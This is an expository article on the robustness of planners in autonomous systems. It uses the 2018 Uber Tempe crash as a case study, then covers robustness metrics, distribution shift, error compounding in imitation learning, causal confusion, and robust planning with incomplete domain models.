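# Robustness of action planning in autonomous systems under real-world conditions

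## What a planner does and what it means for one to be robust

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots all have a planner, the component that chooses what to do next. It takes a goal and an estimate of the current situation, and returns the next actions or a path to follow. A planner is robust to the extent that it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those its builders designed, trained or tested it for. Such differences are common, as when brakes wear, roadworks close a lane, or people cross where there is no crosswalk.

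### The Tempe crash

A well-documented planning failure happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, when a test car that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was running in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the crash in almost tenth-of-a-second detail.

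Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. Over the next few seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, then "other" (an unknown object), then alternated between the two before settling on bicycle. It forecast an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from the track of its past positions, but it discarded the track whenever the class changed. It also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so with neither a goal nor a track it treated the object as stationary. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted, the software predicted that she would continue along the neighbouring lane. None of these forecasts put her in front of the car, although her successive positions led across the road.

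At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed one second of "action suppression", in which the system held back braking while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

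Judging by the recorded speeds, the car could probably have stopped within Uber's own braking limits if, 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had forecast a person crossing instead of a bicycle riding along the next lane. The car was then moving at about 20 m/s and had roughly 47 metres to go. With deceleration building at 5 m/s³ up to the 7 m/s² ceiling, it needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any lag in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and needed about 40.

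Perception failed too, since the software never labelled her a pedestrian. But the sensors had registered something for more than five seconds, and how the system treated an object it could not reliably classify was a design choice. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later reran the sensor data through software that kept an object's track when its label changed and no longer suppressed braking. The simulated car began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The simulation was Uber's own, and the newer software also recognised her as a pedestrian at 88 metres, so we cannot tell how much the planning changes alone would have achieved. Volvo also simulated the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber had switched off. Assuming ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her walking path.

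The NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her and that her failure to watch the road, rather than any of this, was the probable cause. Uber's inadequate risk assessment was among the contributing factors.

### From sensors to motion

Uber's software divided its work in a common way, which *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes for an imagined delivery drone. Perception builds a picture of the drone and its surroundings, prediction infers how other agents and objects will behave, planning chooses a course, and control drives the propellers to follow it. In the Tempe car, perception produced a set of objects with positions, speeds and classes, and prediction attached possible paths to them. The planner started from a premapped route and adjusted it whenever a predicted path crossed the car's own. Control turned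 the resulting motion plans, such as the swerve at 1.5 seconds, into steering, throttle and braking.

A planner in this chain can respond sensibly to its input and still cause a disaster if that input is wrong. Its output also determines where the vehicle goes, and so what the sensors pick up next. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge the whole system as it runs in this loop. Engineers can learn little from a drop in a detector's accuracy at night until they know how the planner responds when the detector misses something.

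Some robots have no separate planner. The second example in the same paper is a household robot arm in which one network takes in the robot's observations and outputs actions. Such a network is a policy, meaning a rule or trained network that maps each situation directly to an action, and it counts as a planner in the wide sense. Many designs fall in between. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists driving systems that produce a path from several camera images, others that produce one from laser scans and a detailed map, and some that go from a description of the state to a control action. These differences matter for any comparison, because fog can directly disrupt a planner that works from camera images, while a test that gives another planner a perfect list of objects leaves out the effects of fog.

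### Kinds of planner

In a rule-based planner, engineers write the behaviour as rules or scoring functions. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), a study of driving planners, describes these planners as interpretable and often backed by safety guarantees. But a rule can be easy to read and still be a bad one, as action suppression was.

A symbolic planner works from a domain model, which describes the possible actions, when each can be taken and what each changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. A spacecraft's model might include the rule that a camera must be warm before it takes a picture, so the planner will schedule the heater first. If the model omits the warm-up time, the plan will look valid but fail when executed.

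An optimisation-based planner has a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves and an objective function to minimise, with terms for things like closeness to obstacles and harsh braking. In model predictive control, a widely used form, the planner computes the best controls for the next few seconds, executes the first fraction of them, and computes again. The boundary with rule-based planning is blurry. The Predictive Driver Model, a driving planner that generates candidate paths and picks the one with the best score, borrows from model predictive control, yet *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* classifies it as rule-based.

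Other planners learn their behaviour from data. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded expert actions, which works until the policy's small mistakes lead it into situations the experts never recorded, a problem called compounding error. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, usually in simulation, so the policy inherits any errors in the simulator and the reward. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs are defined by their inputs and outputs, so they can be trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

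### Measuring robustness

J(P, c) is the performance of planner P under conditions c, for instance the percentage of trips it completes safely, and c₀ is the normal or "nominal" conditions. The loss under c is J(P, c₀) − J(P, c), and a planner is robust if this loss stays small as c varies. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes robustness in much the same way, in terms of the degradation that deviations from nominal conditions cause.

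That leaves open how to sum up many conditions in one number. Average loss is the mean loss over the changed conditions. Worst-case loss is the largest single one. The share of performance retained divides the mean score under changed conditions by the nominal score. Here are two invented planners, with trips completed out of 100:

| | Normal | Rain | Night | Roadworks | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Share retained |
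|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 90 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 18 | 20 | 80% |
| Planner B | 60 | 56 | 54 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 75% |

B is the more robust planner by average loss, but A is more robust by worst-case loss because B's performance drops sharply at roadworks. A also retains a larger share of its trips, because B started from only 60 completed trips and each one it loses is a larger fraction of its total. A completes more trips than B in every column, which neither average nor worst-case loss measures.

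A weak system can degrade less than a strong one and still perform much worse. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested trajectory predictors, the component just upstream of the planner, on recorded traffic. One test held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and then deleted those road users, which ideally should not change the forecast. The error in final position grew by 12% for a deliberately naive predictor, which had no access to the map or to other road users, and by 21% for Wayformer, a far better model. Yet the naive predictor's error after the change was still more than four times Wayformer's (12.8 metres against 2.9). The paper therefore gives two scores, one for quality against a naive baseline and one for stability against the same model trained and tested without the shift. A similar approach seems right for planners, because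 a loss in performance is almost impossible to interpret without the starting score.

A high nominal score cannot replace a robustness test. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of nominal trials and π0.5 in 93.3%. When the benchmark changed conditions while the robot was working, π0.5 did better, succeeding in 73.8% of trials to FastWAM's 70.1%.

An average success rate can also stay the same while a planner's behaviour changes. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 episodes of a household robot with the same 80 after a slight change in camera orientation. The success rate did not change, because four successes had become failures and four failures had become successes. An unchanged success rate is therefore not reassuring by itself when it matters which trips fail, as it does in driving.

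Worst-case loss is undefined until someone specifies which conditions to consider. Theorists write the aim as choosing the planner P that maximises the minimum of J(P, c) over a set C of plausible conditions, and the answer depends heavily on C. The guarantee doesn't cover conditions left out of C, but including too many makes the planner overly cautious. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines C as all models within some radius of the nominal one, and the radius determines how conservative the policy will be. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how large the set should be, and leave that choice to the people who work on applications.

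A planner can gain some robustness with only a modest loss of performance in nominal conditions. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) varied the radius in a single test environment. Without any allowance for change, the average return was 0.366 in nominal conditions and 0.037 under a large change in the dynamics. A radius of 0.2 raised the return under the large change to 0.254, while the robustly trained policies had nominal returns between 0.33 and 0.35. Larger radii brought no clear further gain. The gain under changed dynamics was much larger than the nominal loss here, but one environment is weak evidence that this holds generally.

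### What can change

So far c has stood for any conditions, but they can cause trouble in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. First, the planner may meet new situations, such as an unfamiliar junction or an object missing from its training data. Second, execution may be imperfect, as when a car takes longer to stop on a wet road than its brake command intended. Third, the planner's model may be wrong even though the world hasn't changed. Uber's software, for example, never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing mid-block, although people already did that. Fourth, other agents react to what the planner does. A driver who notices a robot car edging into the lane may speed up to close the gap, so the manoeuvre itself invalidates the forecast it was based on.

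Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact for a single step of interaction. The world is in state s, the system receives observation o and takes action a, the world moves to state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step factors into

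p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one of these factors changes: the starting states, the sensing, the way the hardware carries out the policy, the dynamics of the world, or the reward. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce a different scene each time without any shift, but the dynamics shift if the obstacles start moving two cells per step.

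The four sources match these five factors only loosely. New situations can arise from changes in the starting states or the sensing. Worn brakes alter the dynamics, and changes in other drivers' behavior do too, from a single car's point of view. A wrong model is not one of the five factors, because the fault is in the planner and the world may not have changed.

A shift can also be hidden from the agent. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera image is also mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the agent can't detect the shift from its observations until it moves.

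A claim of robustness should cover only the kinds of change that were tested. Evidence that a policy tolerates odd lighting does not show that it can handle slippery floors, which need a separate test. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected tested a change in the sensing mechanism or in how hardware executes the policy. Across the benchmarks and experiments they examined, no method performed best under every kind of change.

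Failures can also occur without a shift in conditions. Sinha and colleagues point out that a learned model can do badly on rare inputs even when the test conditions match the training conditions exactly, because the training data held too few such cases. The Tempe crash is hard to attribute to novelty, since Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers.

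### The operational design domain

Developers can also restrict the conditions in which a planner runs. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they declare a system fit to operate. In Tempe, Uber allowed its system to drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads but not highways, at any hour, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the geographic limits by engaging only on premapped routes, but the operator had to enforce the weather limits.

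The crash happened inside that domain, on a dry, lit street on a designated route. A declared domain is where a company believes its system is fit to operate, and the company can be wrong. A company can also change its domain quickly. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Robotaxi companies faced operating restrictions again, alongside recalls, in 2025 and 2026.

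## How small errors grow in planners trained by imitation

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers record an expert, pair each situation with the action the expert took, and train a policy to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it needs no reward function or model of how the vehicle moves.

Supervised learning assumes that the examples a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. That is reasonable for classifying photographs, because mislabelling one picture has no effect on the next. But a planner's actions affect what it sees next, so a policy trained to imitate an expert has to handle situations produced by its own driving rather than the expert's. It can therefore cause distribution shift even on a familiar road in good weather.

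An early warning of this came from Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University. His *ALVINN* (1988) introduced a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in a coarse camera image and a laser range image and produced one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

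The generated images showed the road from many positions and angles, so they included views from a badly placed van. Pomerleau also wanted to train the network on real images while a person drove. He expected this to be difficult because the network would need to see recoveries to the road centre after mistakes, as well as accurate driving. A competent driver provides few examples of such recoveries. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported training techniques that let ALVINN learn from a human driver in under five minutes.

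The same weakness appears in much newer planners. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) trained a network called PDM-Open to predict a car's path over the next eight seconds from the centre line of its route and its recent motion. In one simulated scene, its predictions followed the lane the human driver had chosen. But once the simulator executed them, the planner began extrapolating its own errors, and the car eventually left the road.

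### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean the car is off the road. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions at step t, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Let ε be the average of ε_t over all T steps, which engineers can estimate from recordings held back from training. J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. The bound follows in three steps.

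1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert could have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that mistake the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and we know nothing about how it behaves there. At worst it pays 1 on this step and on every later one, which adds up to T − t + 1 and so to no more than T.
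3. Multiplying the probability by the cost and summing over all steps gives J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = T²ε.

Total error can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more later steps that the mistake can disrupt.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving for a planner that decides ten times a second, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is also the highest cost the task allows, so the bound rules out nothing here. We can get a more informative number by assuming that the policy has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers from it. It then has a 63% chance of going wrong within the 100 steps, and its expected extra cost is about 37. The table compares this with a policy whose mistakes each add cost for only one step.

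| Steps (T) | Each mistake costs one step (εT) | First mistake spoils all remaining steps | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

When the task becomes ten times longer, the cost rises tenfold for the policy that recovers and about seventyfold for the one that doesn't.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a proof for the recovering case. Imagine that the policy drives for t steps and the expert then takes over, and compare this with a drive in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ only in who chooses the action at step t. If the policy and the expert agree there, the costs are equal. If they disagree, the wrong action adds at most some amount u, given that the expert drives from then on. Handing the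 policy one more step at a time, until it drives the whole way, gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. The extra cost in the example is at most 1 when u = 1 and at most 5 when u = 5. If a wrong action puts the car in a ditch, u is close to T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

But in this second bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which a test on the expert's recordings doesn't measure. For example, a policy could disagree with the expert 1% of the time in the middle of the lane and half the time a metre to the side. So linear growth requires that mistakes can be undone and that the policy chooses well after making them. Behaviour cloning doesn't specifically train the policy to choose well after a mistake, which is why the same paper proposes DAgger, in which the expert labels situations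 that the policy has reached.

Both bounds assume that the cost of each step is limited and that ε counts every disagreement with the expert, however slight. The quadratic bound is tight in the sense that some problems do behave this badly, though typical driving tasks may not. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example whose exact formula gives about 29 expected mistakes for ε = 0.01 and T = 100.

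### When the penalty for long tasks disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, under certain conditions, behaviour cloning avoids much of the penalty that the quadratic bound implies for long tasks. Many researchers had concluded from that bound that behaviour cloning is a poor choice for such tasks.

An error rate of 1% over 100 steps averages one mistake per run. If the mistakes are scattered, most runs contain at least one and can go wrong. But the policy might instead be wrong on all 100 steps of one run in a hundred and perfect in the other 99. Its average extra cost is then at most 1, because only 1% of runs can go wrong and no run can add more than 100. The per-step error rate is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the damage. The share of runs with at least one mistake is a better guide. For a deterministic expert, this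 share is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because both encounter the same situations until they first disagree.

Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss keeps this share small. The loss at each step is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, and adding it up over a run amounts to fitting the probability of the expert's run as a whole. Suppose there are n recorded runs, a deterministic expert and a finite set Π of candidate policies. With J now standing for reward, so that higher is better, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

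J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the range of the total reward for a run. T appears nowhere in the formula. If a run earns one point for arriving, R is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, where the standard analysis of behaviour cloning gives T².

The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. The candidates must also share parameters across steps, as a single network does, because otherwise log|Π| grows with T. When the expert acts partly at random and every step is rewarded, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

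Human driving fits these conditions badly. The same driver will accept a gap in traffic one day and refuse it the next, and drivers act on things that are missing from the policy's input, such as eye contact with a pedestrian. The theorem shows that quadratic growth is avoidable in principle, but not that a cloned driving planner avoids it. Foster and colleagues also ran tests on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game Beamrider, and the gap to the expert did not grow with task length in either. However, the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably much easier for a network to represent than a person's behavior.

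### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Counting exact disagreements with the expert makes sense for board-game moves but little sense for steering angles, which a policy will almost never reproduce exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner can estimate a well-behaved function to within about 1/n from n perfect samples and still have an expected exact-match error of 1. The quadratic bound is uninformative at ε = 1, and the guarantee for the logarithmic loss has the same problem because it also relies on matching the expert exactly. For continuous actions, it makes more sense to measure the size of the deviation and ask whether small deviations stay small.

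Simchowitz and colleagues show that small errors can grow exponentially even in systems where any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. They construct problems of this kind in which a policy can match the expert's actions to within ε in the expert's own situations, yet perform worse than the expert over T steps by at least order 1.05^T · ε, up to a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps, the factor 1.05^T is about 130. The result covers every policy that is smooth, has no memory and has the same randomness in every situation. It holds however the policy learns from the recordings, including by offline reinforcement learning.

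The errors grow because imitation doesn't teach the policy how the system responds to a correction. A simplified example in the same paper tracks a single number x, the distance from the expert's path. The next value of x is ρx + u in one possible system and −ρx + u in the other, where u is the policy's action and ρ is slightly above 1. Near the path, a smooth policy that leaves the system at rest when x is zero acts roughly like u = kx, so each step multiplies the distance by k + ρ in the first system and by k − ρ in the second. With ρ = 1.05, choosing k = −1.05 removes the error at once in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. No value of k makes the error shrink in both. The expert's recordings can't show which system the policy is in, because the expert stays at x = 0.

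Without control, that simplified system drifts away from the path. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that settle without control, so doing nothing would be safe. But the recordings show how the expert acts in one direction, and a policy that copies those actions removes the coupling that kept one of the systems stable. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on this construction, execution error rose during training while error on held-back recordings fell. Random control inputs did better than any of the trained policies.

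Diffusion policies, which generate an action by sampling from a learned distribution, had lower error there than plain behaviour cloning, and action chunking, in which the robot executes several predicted actions before observing again, reduced it further. If the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, the error of plain behaviour cloning is guaranteed to grow at most linearly with T, even when the system needs the expert's corrections to stay stable. Without that variety, and in a system that can be unstable when left alone, the worst-case error is of order 2^T · ε for any policy learned from the recordings alone, whatever its form.

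These are deliberately hard worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with task length in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, so continuous actions allow exponential growth but don't guarantee it. Ordinary lane keeping probably lies in between. A car whose heading is one degree off at 20 m/s moves sideways by about a third of a metre every second and doesn't drift back by itself, but the error doesn't double at every step either. The policy's next actions matter more, and they depend on whether its training data included off-centre cars. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, a benchmark that adds noise to a simulated car's controls, still list the lack of robust recovery behaviour as a common weakness of planners trained by imitation.

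### Causal confusion

The bounds so far take the error rate as given, but a cloned policy can have a very low error rate because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which works well on the recordings but badly on the road. The same network learns to watch for pedestrians when the dashboard is masked out.

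An invented example shows why the recordings fail to expose the mistake. Suppose that in 1,000 frames the expert brakes once, for 50 frames in a row, and the light follows the brake by one frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so its error rate is 0.2%. But the first of those errors is a failure to start braking. On the road, the policy never brakes, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

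Expert actions change slowly, so the previous action predicts the next one well. A planner can therefore learn to repeat the previous action from any input that reveals it, not just a dashboard light. Pomerleau guarded against a similar problem in 1988. His network, ALVINN, had an input unit for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an output unit for the same fact about the current image. He set the input at random early in training, because the network would otherwise have copied it to the output.

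de Haan and colleagues tested the effect directly on two control tasks, MountainCar and a hopping robot, and on three Atari games. In the "confounded" condition, they added the expert's previous action to the policy's input, in the games as a small number printed on the screen. In the "original" condition they left the game images unchanged, and in the control tasks they replaced the added value with random noise. The networks had the same architecture and trained on the same demonstrations, and all reached almost zero error on held-back expert data. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's held-back actions better than the original policy did, and played worse.

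That design plants the misleading clue on purpose, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a more natural case. Wang and colleagues trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with access to the car's past positions and one without. The policy with the history had the better validation score (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did, and averaged 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The spreads around the intervention and collision figures overlap, and the experiment didn't isolate copying as the cause, but causal confusion would produce this pattern.

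Dauner and colleagues found a similar pattern on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Giving PDM-Open two seconds of the car's past motion as well as its current state raised its score for matching the human driver's path from 69 to 72 out of 100, but lowered its closed-loop score (CLS) from 51 to 38 in traffic that reacted to the car. The CLS rates simulated driving for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. When the network also received the centre line of its route, its CLS in reactive traffic was 54 with or without the history. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths instead, adding the history lowered the CLS by 3 points. The centre line seems to have removed most of the harm, perhaps because the network no longer had to rely on the car's past motion to guess where it was heading.

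It is still unclear whether larger datasets or larger models eliminate causal confusion. More data should help if the input shows what the expert was reacting to, because each new recording adds moments when braking starts and the shortcut fails. The theorem of Foster and colleagues also suggests that more data should help, since under its conditions the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the moments when braking starts remain the same small share of the data, which may be why some of the confounded policies needed so many more demonstrations.

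More recordings of the same kind can't supply a cause that the input leaves out. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause, which makes the expert brake and turns on the brake light. A policy whose input omits the hazard has no better clue than the light, however large the network or the dataset. PDM-Open trained on about 177,000 samples and its history input still hurt performance, but it is a very small network and a poor guide to how a large one would behave. In 2026, Canevaro and colleagues still list causal confusion among the limits of imitation planners, although their benchmark measures the effects of unfamiliar cities and noisy controls without isolating the effect of causal confusion.

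## How plans fail when the model of actions is wrong

A symbolic planner searches a domain model, usually one that engineers wrote by hand. It doesn't imitate an expert, so it can't learn a false cause from recordings. But if the domain model is wrong, the planner can produce a plan that is valid in the model and fails in the real world.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel from a mailroom to an office, and the door between them is shut. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "robot in mailroom". The domain model has four actions:

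| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | Robot in mailroom | Door open | None |
| Load parcel | Robot in mailroom, parcel in mailroom | Parcel on robot | Parcel in mailroom |
| Drive to office | Robot in mailroom, door open | Robot in office | Robot in mailroom |
| Unload parcel | Robot in office, parcel on robot | Parcel in office | Parcel on robot |

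An action a is applicable in state s if s contains all its preconditions. To get the next state, (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), the planner removes the facts in Del(a) from s and then adds those in Add(a). The plan "open, load, drive, unload" reaches the goal "parcel in office". So does "load, open, drive, unload", and the table gives no reason to prefer either order.

Now suppose the door opens only for a robot whose electronic badge is on, and the engineer left this precondition out of the model. The robot carries out "open door", but the door stays shut and the robot can't drive through. Naive replanning also fails. If the robot observes that the door is still shut and requests a new plan, it gets "open door" again, because the model hasn't changed.

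A failure caused by an uncertain effect can stay hidden for longer. For example, the loading arm might drop one parcel in ten while the model predicts "parcel on robot" every time. After a drop, the robot can travel all the way to the office before any precondition fails, because driving doesn't require a parcel.

A plan can fail because of timing even when every action works. Suppose a robot opens a door, loads a parcel, and then drives through the doorway. If the door closes by itself after 30 seconds and loading takes 40 seconds instead of the usual 20, the robot reaches a closed door. Loading the parcel before opening the door would have avoided this, but the two orders are equivalent in a model without durations.

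Finally, a colleague may carry the parcel to the office while the robot is opening the door. No action in the model accounts for this. The goal has already been met, but the robot still tries to load a parcel that is no longer there.

### Scoring a plan against a doubtful model

Engineers often know which parts of a model they are unsure of. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, let them mark an action's possible preconditions and effects alongside the certain ones. The formulation goes back to a 2013 paper, *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do. Each doubtful item has a weight between 0 and 1, the engineer's estimate of how likely it is to be real, with a default of 1/2. Deciding every item one way or the other gives one completed model, so K doubtful items give 2^K completed models.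 The robustness of a plan π is

R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over the completed models Dᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

If the doubts are independent, Pr(Dᵢ) is a product with one factor per item. That factor is the item's weight w if the item is real in Dᵢ, and 1 − w if it isn't.

Suppose the engineer suspects that opening the door requires the badge to be on, that loading requires an unlocked tray, and that driving requires an unplugged charging cable. Each suspected precondition independently has a probability of 1/2 of being real. At the start, the badge is off, the tray is locked and the cable is plugged in. The four-step plan therefore works only if none of the three preconditions is real, which is true in one of eight equally likely models, so R = 1/8. If the planner adds the step "switch on badge", it no longer matters whether the door needs the badge, and R rises to 1/4. Adding steps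 to unlock the tray and unplug the cable would raise R to 1.

The weights determine which extra step is worth adding. If the badge requirement has weight 0.9, the original plan scores 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the badge step raises the score tenfold, to 0.25. If its weight is 0.1, the same step raises the score only from 0.225 to 0.25.

This example assumes that the three possible requirements are independent. If one overnight software update had introduced either all three or none of them, the original plan would succeed with probability 1/2, not 1/8, and adding the badge step alone would not improve its chances. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that richer probability models could represent such links, but expect them to require too much extra knowledge from the people writing the domain. The measure also assumes that the true model is among the completed ones, so it does not account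 for requirements that nobody thought to list, which are probably more dangerous than the listed ones.

Under this definition, an action whose preconditions fail leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues, which can raise a plan's score. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two actions may have an unmet precondition, and the second may achieve the goal by itself. The plan succeeds in six of eight completed models, but it would succeed in only four if any failed action ruined the plan. The lenient rule lets a planner add backup actions. It suits a door that fails to open, but not a robot arm that breaks something when it tries an action at the wrong moment.

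Computing R exactly is hard. Thirty doubtful items give about a billion completed models, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. They first looked for robust plans by translating the task into conformant probabilistic planning, where a planner seeks a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a required probability without observing anything. This worked only on small problems. The 2017 article adds PISA, a planner that uses the robustness measure to guide a randomised search. PISA handles much larger problems, and in most of the tested domains it beat a leading planner for incomplete models on both plan quality and planning time.

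### Noise in the starting conditions

A domain model can have all the right actions and still contain slightly wrong numbers. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez et al., 2025) measures how much such errors matter. It distinguishes executable plans, in which every action is applicable when its turn comes, from valid plans, which are executable and also reach the goal. For example, if a robot carries out every action in its plan but delivers a parcel to the wrong desk, the plan was executable but not valid.

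One method estimates a plan's robustness, meaning the probability that it reaches the goal, by varying only the initial state. It turns constants such as air drag into variables so that they can vary too, draws many initial states from historical data or an assumed distribution, and simulates the same plan from each. If the plan reaches the goal in S of N runs, a uniform prior gives a Beta distribution for the robustness with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1, from which the method takes a 95% interval.

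They restrict the analysis to tasks where the noise can't make any action inapplicable, which they call execution-invariant. In their toy example, a car can always accelerate or brake, whatever its drag, so errors change where it stops but never block a step. The car must stop between 99 and 101 units from its start. A slow plan takes 25 time units and a fast one takes 17. With 1,000 samples per setting, the 95% intervals for the probability of success were:

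| Error in drag and acceleration | Slow plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 99–100% | 54–60% |
| Up to 5% | 18–22% | 9–12% |
| Up to 10% | 8–12% | 4–7% |

Both plans are valid in the nominal model, so a planner that only checks validity may return either one. The slow plan keeps the car below the speed at which drag sets in, so an error in the drag figure matters less. But a 5% error makes both plans fail, because acceptable stopping points span only 2% of the distance and the car cannot correct itself on the way.

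Exact goals are often stricter than the job requires, so Percassi and colleagues also compute the smallest margin of error around the goal that would let a plan succeed 90% of the time. They tried this on traffic lights along a major road in Yorkshire, using 90 weekday-morning cases from January and February 2022. The noise was the real variation in the number of vehicles on each stretch of road and the share that turned at each junction. The goal was to get enough vehicles through the corridor without overloading its exit. Robustness varied considerably among plans for ten different days, while the choice between two search heuristics usually made little difference.

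Under the most probable estimate, a tolerance of around 5% was usually enough for 90% robustness. The conservative estimate, which uses the lower end of the interval, required about 20%. Much of that gap probably comes from the sample size. With 90 cases, a plan must succeed in about 87 for the lower end to pass 90%, but with 1,000 cases, about 920 successes are enough.

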